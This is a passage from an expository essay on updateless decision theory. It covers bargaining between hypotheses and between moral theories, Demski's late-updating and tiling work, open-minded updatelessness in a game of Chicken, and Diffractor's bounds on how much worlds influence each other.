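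Exponents don't help when the worlds that gain from a policy and the worlds that lose from it are in separate hypotheses. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that puts heads and tails in one hypothesis pays, because paying gains $4,950 on average. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying gains $10,000 under heads but loses $100 under tails, so the rule forbids it. An agent with only one hypothesis is an ordinary updateless agent. If every world is its own hypothesis, no world gets less than it would under the updater's policy, but the agent gives up the bargains that made updateless choice attractive.

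The guarantee applies to the true world individually only if that world is a separate hypothesis. If it is grouped with other worlds, the guarantee covers only the group's average, and the agent can still accept a worse outcome in the true world in exchange for better outcomes in the others.

### What the updater would have done

Each hypothesis is guaranteed only what the updater's policy gives it. Suppose the machine could learn nothing about which world it was in. An updater that gave puppy-world a weight of one in a million would then always make rainbows, so puppy-world would start from zero. It would also stay there, because giving it anything would take something from rainbow-world.

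Where evidence is available, the amount needed to offset a small prior weight grows logarithmically as the weight shrinks, as it does for an updater. Once enough evidence is likely to arrive, the agent won't sacrifice the true world for small gains in other worlds. The protection also fails in the same cases as an updater's. If an updater never tries the second slot machine, or keeps pressing the left button because of a dogmatic prior, the true world gets a poor disagreement point.

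Demski allows the disagreement point to come from Thompson sampling instead, which means acting on a hypothesis drawn at random with probability equal to its weight. A hypothesis that the evidence never confirms then keeps a share equal to its weight. Without any evidence, puppy-world would get 0.00018 of a possible 180.

### Bargaining between moral theories

Philosophers have studied the same mathematics as a way to act under moral uncertainty. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat moral theories as the bargainers and use a person's credence in each theory as the exponent on its gain. The main alternative is to maximize expected choiceworthiness, the credence-weighted sum of an option's value under each theory. Unlike bargaining, this requires a common scale for all the theories.

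One of their suggestions is to set the disagreement point at the worst that each theory could get from the available options. If there are only two options and two theories that disagree about them, the solution is to choose each theory's favourite with a probability equal to one's credence in that theory. The credences matter much less when a good compromise is available. In their example, each theory's favourite option is worth 1 to that theory and 0 to the other, and a third option is worth 0.7 to both. The solution is to choose the third option if one's credence in each theory is between 30 and 70 per cent.

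The choice of disagreement point can affect the outcome in strange ways. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine a philanthropist, Abdullah, torn between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans.

| Proposal | Value if all animals count | Value if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a local disease | 15 | 9 |
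| Harmful experiments on rats | −50 | 0 |

Suppose his credence is evenly divided. Without the rat experiments, the two theories' worst outcomes are 10 and 0, and eradicating the disease has the largest product, at 5 × 9 = 45. Adding the experiments lowers the first theory's worst outcome to −50. Eradicating the disease then scores 65 × 9 = 585 and cash scores 60 × 10 = 600, so cash wins because of an option that nobody would fund. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt would avoid this by ignoring dominated options when they set the disagreement point. Demski's version also avoids it, as long as the extra option does not change what an updater would do.

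Kaczmarek and colleagues instead treat each theory as owning a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in it. The disagreement point is the outcome if each theory spends its share as it likes. Someone with equal credence in a theory that favors more births and one that favors fewer would then split their money between fertility treatment and contraception, whose effects cancel out. If malaria nets have some value under both theories, both do better by agreeing to spend everything on nets.

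Applying this to worlds would give puppy-world a millionth of the machine's output, however much evidence there was for it. Logarithmic utility gives it the same share, which is far less than the 90 it gets when an updater's policy is the disagreement point.

Indivisible choices are harder to share among theories. For these, Kaczmarek and colleagues consider a lottery in which each theory's chance of winning equals the agent's credence in it. Someone who is 10 per cent confident that they should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others would then push him with a probability of 10 per cent. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible, and another finds it wildly unattractive. They also consider taking whichever option the lottery makes most likely, but then a theory with a credence of one in a million would again usually have no effect on the choice.

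### Small credences and fanaticism

Bargaining resists fanaticism because multiplying a theory's stakes by any number leaves the solution unchanged. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects can't suffer. Because there are about 10¹⁹ insects, maximizing expected value would still lead her to devote nearly all her time and money to their welfare. If she instead used bargaining, with each theory's worst outcome as the disagreement point, and had only two causes to choose between, insects would get a share of her resources equal to her credence that they can suffer.

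An improbable theory can still determine the choice if the disagreement point is bad enough for its rival. Suppose a theory with 99 per cent credence values two options at 1 and 0, and a theory with 1 per cent values them at 0 and 1. If disagreement would leave the first at −1,000 and the second at 0, the first gains at least 1,000 from any deal, and getting its preferred option would raise that gain by only 0.1 per cent. The second theory's whole gain depends on which option is chosen, so the bargaining solution is the option the second theory prefers.

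Scale invariance also protects only the bargain itself, not the disagreement point. An updater with unbounded utility may pay Pascal's mugger. If that updater's policy is the disagreement point, bargaining starts from a policy of handing over the wallet, and the agent can't switch to keeping it without making the hypothesis that the mugger is genuine worse off. With Thompson sampling as the disagreement point, the agent would hand over the wallet only with the tiny probability it gives to that hypothesis.

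Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think it is unclear whether resisting fanaticism is an advantage, and they object to bargaining for a different reason. The rule takes the logarithm of each theory's average, so it treats splitting a donation between two charities and tossing a coin for the whole sum as equally good whenever the averages match. Most people who want to split their money would not be just as happy with the coin toss. In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining worse than at least one form of maximizing expected choiceworthiness, but in the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they call it an open question which is better.

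### One bargain or many

Their other main objection concerns how much a single bargain should cover. In their example, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly split between a utilitarian theory, on which the donation is the more important choice, and common-sense morality, on which the killing is.

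| Jenny's choices | Utilitarian theory | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, fund homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, fund homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If she settles both questions in one bargain, she picks the option each theory ranks higher on the question where that theory has more at stake, and both theories score 9. If she bargains over each question separately, she tosses a fair coin for each, and both theories score 0 on average.

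Greaves and Cotton-Barratt accept that the most fundamental description of a choice includes everything the person will ever decide, but nobody can use that description in practice. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the bargain should cover whatever plans the person can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide both questions together, but no human could settle on a plan for the rest of their life. An ideal updateless agent doesn't have this problem, because it chooses a complete policy at the start and so makes only one bargain. Any real agent must break that bargain into smaller ones, and each time it does, it may miss trades that would have improved the outcome under every hypothesis.

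## Letting evidence change the agent's weights

Bargaining protects an improbable world by changing how the agent combines its hypotheses. Another approach lets the weights change, but later than an updater would change them. The agent keeps its old weights long enough to collect some rewards like Omega's, then updates on the evidence. An improbable world is at risk only until then, but the agent misses any reward that depended on keeping the old weights for longer.

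### The same coin every week

In Demski's weekly mugging, Omega keeps asking for $100 because of a single coin toss. Demski assumes that the agent values each additional dollar equally but discounts later money slightly, to keep the totals finite. An updateless agent pays forever, because each payment is worth $4,950 on average under its prior.

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* treats this as a failure to learn and states two conditions a learning agent might meet. Let P₀ be the original prior and Pₙ the result of conditioning it on the agent's first *n* observations.

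- *Eventual Learning*: at each time *t*, the agent follows the policy that is best according to P_f(t), where f(t) never decreases and grows without limit.
- *Learning-UDT*: for every *n*, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions are best according to Pₙ.

In the definition of Eventual Learning, f(t) is the number of observations the agent has taken into account by time *t*. An ordinary updater has f(t) = t. An updateless agent has f(t) = 0 forever, which Eventual Learning rules out. An intermediate agent conditions on its older observations and treats the recent ones as an updateless agent would.

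Demski describes a slow learner that still learns to pay Omega if Omega tosses a new coin each week. Suppose an agent takes evidence into account 52 weeks late. With a new coin every week, the agent pays because it has not yet taken the latest result into account. If Omega keeps using the same coin, the agent pays for 52 weeks, loses $5,200, and then takes the report of tails into account and stops.

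Learning-UDT is much harder to meet, because the agent must eventually satisfy P₀, P₁, P₂ and every later prior at once. In the weekly mugging, paying forever is best under P₀, but refusing is best under any prior that includes the report of tails, so no agent can meet the condition. If Omega stopped asking after ten weeks, an agent could pay ten times and meet the condition from then on, because the best action would no longer depend on which prior it used. Learning-UDT is therefore partly a condition on the prior, whose links between worlds must eventually stop mattering. Demski leaves open which priors satisfy it and are still broad enough to learn from, and also does not insist that a rational agent must meet Eventual Learning.

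### How late updating protects the true world

Suppose again that a policy loses L in the true world, which has weight *w*, and gains G in a rival world of weight *v*. Once the agent has taken *n* observations into account, its odds in favour of the true world are typically about (w/v) × exp(nD), where D is the average evidence per observation. This works even if the worlds are linked. The rival may reward the agent for what it would do after observations it never makes there, but conditioning removes all the versions of the rival in which the observations came out differently. The agent refuses the loss once

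n > ln( vG / (wL) ) / D

If the true world has a prior weight of one in a million, a rival has a weight of 0.1, and the loss equals the gain, then with the 70 per cent coin the agent stops after taking about 140 tosses into account. An updater needs the same number.

How long the agent takes to reach 140 depends on f.

| Tosses taken into account by time *t* | Tosses before the agent stops, if *w* is one in a million | Tosses before the agent stops, if *w* is one in a trillion |
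|---|---|---|
| *t* (an ordinary updater) | 140 | 308 |
| *t* − 1,000 | 1,140 | 1,308 |
| *t*/2 | 280 | 616 |
| √*t* | 19,600 | 95,000 |
| log₂ *t* | About 10⁴² | About 5 × 10⁹² |

Every row satisfies Eventual Learning, even the last, where the agent would not stop within any realistic lifetime. A fixed delay is far better because it adds the same number of tosses whatever the weight, so the total still grows only with the logarithm of 1/w.

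Late updating can't undo an early loss. If the rival rewards the agent for giving up everything on its first day, the agent does so before any evidence affects its weights. Late updating also fails wherever ordinary updating fails, for instance when both worlds predict the same observations.

### The price of updating late

The agent that runs a year behind also misses most of what Omega offers. Suppose it values each week's money 0.1 per cent less than the previous week's. Before the toss, paying forever is worth about $4.95 million, while paying for 52 weeks is worth about $250,000. An agent that knew of the deal in advance would give up as much as $4.7 million to make its later self keep paying. It therefore has a reason to rewrite itself, because its earlier and later preferences still conflict, and updateless choice was meant to remove that conflict.

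A commenter on Demski's essay argued that this dilemma has no general solution, because an agent can't know in advance which updates are safe. For any given fact, some being might punish the agent for taking it into account. Demski replied that the agent could accept Omega's offer a limited number of times, or some fraction of the time, to get part of the benefit without sacrificing too much. The commenter thought this didn't resolve the dilemma, since the agent would still face the same choice on each occasion.

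Demski gives a small example in which the agent stops paying because of the money it has already lost, not because of the time that has passed or any evidence. Omega will come five times, the agent starts with $500, and it maximizes the product of its final wealth under heads and under tails, as in a Nash bargain. Paying once gives 10,500 × 400, or 4.2 million. Paying twice gives 20,500 × 300, or 6.15 million, and paying three times gives 6.1 million. So the agent pays twice and keeps $300 if the coin landed tails.

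The researcher Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on the essay, agrees that an agent can't both learn and stay perfectly updateless. Kosoy thinks agents should be updateless about physical facts but learn about logical ones. Such an agent would keep paying Omega over a coin toss, but would eventually stop if Omega used a digit of pi. Learning only about logical facts gives no extra protection to a true world that differs from its rivals in physical facts, as Earth presumably differs from Lizard World.

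### Whether an updateless agent would keep its own rule

Even if an agent that updates late wants to rewrite itself, an updateless agent might not want to stay as it is. In 2024, Demski knew of no proof that it would. *Seeking Collaborators*, a description of Demski's research plans, mentions only a limited result for a related kind of agent. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) then sketched several proofs. They say a property of an agent *tiles* if the agent has no motive to change it, because the property then repeats over time like tiles on a floor.

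Demski and colleagues' simplest theorem covers an updateless agent that compares whole policies. For any policy that involves rewriting itself, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without any rewriting. For example, a robot could pretend to work on its circuits with a soldering iron. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, both policies have the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in one calculation at the start and never has to trust a later self.

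They therefore also study Dai's original version, which chooses one act at a time. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself, as the choice between asking for $10 and asking for $20 showed. It would then have a reason to turn itself into an agent that compares whole policies, so the theorems for this version have to assume that such problems don't arise.

The most detailed of these theorems allows the agent to be unsure what it will do later, but it needs strong assumptions. Each rewrite may change only one of the agent's responses, and the agent must value its later choice at least as highly as the best available act, without knowing which act that is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. An unsigned later note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, claims that the agent can misjudge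 this value as long as its errors shrink with experience, so that any temptation to rewrite itself averages out to zero. That argument adds further assumptions, and its proofs need independent checking.

These results don't protect the true world if the agent's prior gives it a low weight, because the agent judges every change by that original prior. An agent that gives Earth a weight of one in a million and Lizard World a weight of 0.1 sees no reason to stop sacrificing Earth, and if the theorem applies to this agent, its bad prior is as stable as a good one would be.

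The theorem may not apply. A broad prior probably includes worlds that reward agents for rewriting themselves, and unless their effects cancel out, these worlds violate the assumption that only outward behaviour matters. A commenter on Demski's 2024 essay raised a less exotic difficulty. Suppose a person is programming a machine that will have to make a choice in a thousand years. The person's decision is evidence about what other people would do, while the machine's decision would be evidence about what other very advanced machines would do. Making the choice now could therefore have a different expected utility from leaving it to the machine, even if the resulting act is the same. Demski agreed that a proof would have to rule this out by assumption, but thought the assumption was in the spirit of the theory.

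Demski and colleagues see a more basic problem for agents with limited time to think. Such an agent's earliest beliefs are nearly arbitrary because it has not yet worked out what follows from what, so committing to them forever would make little sense. Demski and colleagues want the agent to behave as if it had updated whenever that is advantageous, but they don't yet know how to write down a prior that produces this behavior.

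### Possibilities the agent had not thought of

The true world may have had no weight at all because the agent never thought of it. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin ask what an updateless agent should do when a new possibility occurs to it. A *closed-minded* agent ignores the possibility and keeps its plan. An *open-minded* agent asks what prior it should have had at the start, given everything it can now conceive of, and switches to the policy that is best under that prior. They worry that early AI systems may rush to commit themselves before their rivals do, and so commit before they have thought of everything that matters.

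Their example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a driver who moves first but can predict her perfectly. Alice gets 0 if the driver swerves and she doesn't, −1 if she swerves after he drives on, and −10 if they crash. A normal driver swerves if he predicts she will never back down. Alice therefore adopts a policy of never backing down and expects to get 0.

Alice does not consider that the driver may be crazy, meaning that he drives on whatever she does, until she sees him drive on. If she then decides that she should have given a crazy driver a weight of *c*, never backing down is worth −10*c*, and swerving when he drives on is worth −1. She should swerve if *c* is above one tenth. With a weight of one half, for example, she compares −5 with −1 and swerves, whereas a closed-minded Alice would crash.

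Alice gives the new possibility the weight it should have had at the start, and then judges whole policies by that weight. She does not condition on having seen the driver keep going. Suppose she settles on a weight of one in twenty. Never backing down is then worth −0.5, which is better than −1, so she keeps going. A normal driver would have foreseen this and swerved, so Alice can work out that the driver in front of her must be crazy, but her policy still makes her crash into him. Open-mindedness gave the true world a positive weight, but the weight was too small to make her swerve.

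A normal driver can also exploit open-mindedness. If he knows that Alice will swerve once she thinks of crazy drivers, he can deliberately drive on to make her think of them, and she then gets −1 instead of 0. She could prevent this by refusing to revise her prior whenever revising would let someone exploit her, but then she would crash if the driver really was crazy. Macé and colleagues show that no agent can always both avoid exploitation and follow the best policy under its revised prior. They think following the best policy matters more.

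The way the agent sets its new prior affects how much a revision helps a world it had already considered. Under reverse Bayesianism, a popular proposal, adding a possibility should leave the ratios between the old probabilities unchanged. The ratio v/w between two old worlds then stays the same, and so does the largest loss the agent will accept in one of them for a given gain in the other. Some philosophers reject the proposal as a general rule, because thinking of a new possibility can itself be evidence about the old ones.

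The agent could also change its principles for setting priors. Alice might begin by giving every kind of driver equal weight, and later decide to consider how likely evolution is to produce crazy ones. Macé and colleagues think agents should plausibly be able to reconsider their commitments on such grounds, but leave the details open. Such a change could raise a neglected world's weight or lower it further. The agent can't simply adopt the principle of favouring whichever world its observations support, because that would amount to updating.

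An open-minded agent may want to become closed-minded. Macé and colleagues think it would want this only if staying open-minded takes more computation or might lead it to beliefs or values it does not now endorse, or if others treat closed-minded agents differently. For instance, other agents may find a fixed policy easier to simulate, which makes it a more effective commitment.

### Limits on how much worlds affect each other

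Another way to let an updateless agent learn is to keep its rule unchanged and limit the links in its prior. An updateless agent already acts on evidence when whoever links the worlds uses the same evidence. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value. Omega asks for $10 if the coin lands heads, and may give the agent $100 if it lands tails. Before the toss that counts, the agent sees some practice tosses.

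Suppose ten practice tosses all land heads, which raises the probability of another head to 11/12. With the same prior and evidence, whether the agent should pay depends on how the reward is linked to its choices. If Omega rewards the agent for what it would have done after seeing those same ten tosses, the agent should refuse to pay, because paying is worthwhile only if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the chance of getting the $100 instead depends on how likely the agent was to pay across all the practice tosses it might have seen, the agent should pay whatever it saw, just as if the coin were fair.

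A prior could therefore allow learning if it excluded links that ignore the evidence forever. Diffractor (2024), in *UDT1.01*, tries to work out how limited the links must be. An agent with two possible observations and two possible acts at each of ten steps has about 10³⁰⁸ policies. For each policy, some possible world rewards exactly that policy and punishes any departure from it. No agent can do well in all of these worlds, so *UDT1.01* concludes that an updateless agent can learn only if its prior covers a narrower class.

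Diffractor proposes considering worlds in which each act's effect on the probability of an observation does not depend on the rest of the policy. In these worlds, the *influence* of one history on another is the most that changing the act at the first can shift the probability of what the agent sees next at the second. An influence of 0.03, for example, is a shift of three percentage points. If a hundred histories each had that much influence on the same observation, the right acts at all of them would together shift its probability by 300 percentage points, which is impossible. The influences on any one observation can therefore add up to at most 1.

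This excludes lizards who withdraw their whole reward after a single departure, because with such lizards the effect of each act depends on all the others. Lizards could still divide the reward between histories, but each history would have only a small influence on it.

As a rough guide, Diffractor compares a history's influence on the very first observation with the probability of reaching that history. If the influence is greater, the agent's act there mainly serves its interests at the start. Otherwise, the act mainly serves its interests in the situation it has reached. The influences on the first observation add up to at most 1, so the agent should expect to act mainly for its interests at the start less than once on average.

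However, that average is taken over the agent's own prior. The prior gives each history at least *w* times its probability in the true world, so the average number of such acts in the true world can be as high as 1/w, or a million if the weight is one in a million. The limit guarantees that the agent will eventually stop, but the guarantee weakens in proportion to 1/w, as it does for an agent with no such limit, rather than in proportion to the logarithm of 1/w. The guarantee also covers only the first observation, and influences on many later observations can add up. Diffractor warns that in histories the agent considers very improbable, it may keep deferring to its past self forever.

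Diffractor's rule also lets the agent use some evidence when worlds are linked. For each link, the agent adopts the beliefs of its most recent past self that did not yet know which of the linked worlds it was in. With Omega's coin, that is the agent just before it learned the result, when it already knew a great deal about coins and Omega. This doesn't help if the agent's first observation told it that it was on Earth rather than in Lizard World, because the last self that was unsure had only the original weights. The project looks unfinished. Diffractor considers some of its assumptions worryingly strong, and the sequence page lists only five of the ten planned posts, with the full algorithm due in the eighth.

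An imagined critic in Demski's 2024 essay objects that reality doesn't have to fit such a limit. If Omega really can return every week because of one coin toss, a prior that excludes endless links gives the true world a weight of zero. That violates Cromwell's rule, and the critic says it amounts to advising people to be delusional. Demski concedes that nothing in reality rules out the weekly mugging or Lizard World.

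Demski still thinks the limit is worth studying, and compares it to researchers' common assumption that no mistake is fatal when learning by trial and error. Nobody believes this about the real world, but without it an agent may never dare to explore. Demski also suspects that a limit may come from the agent itself. A link affects an agent's choice only if the agent believes in it, and an agent with limited computing power can believe in only finitely many specific links at a time.
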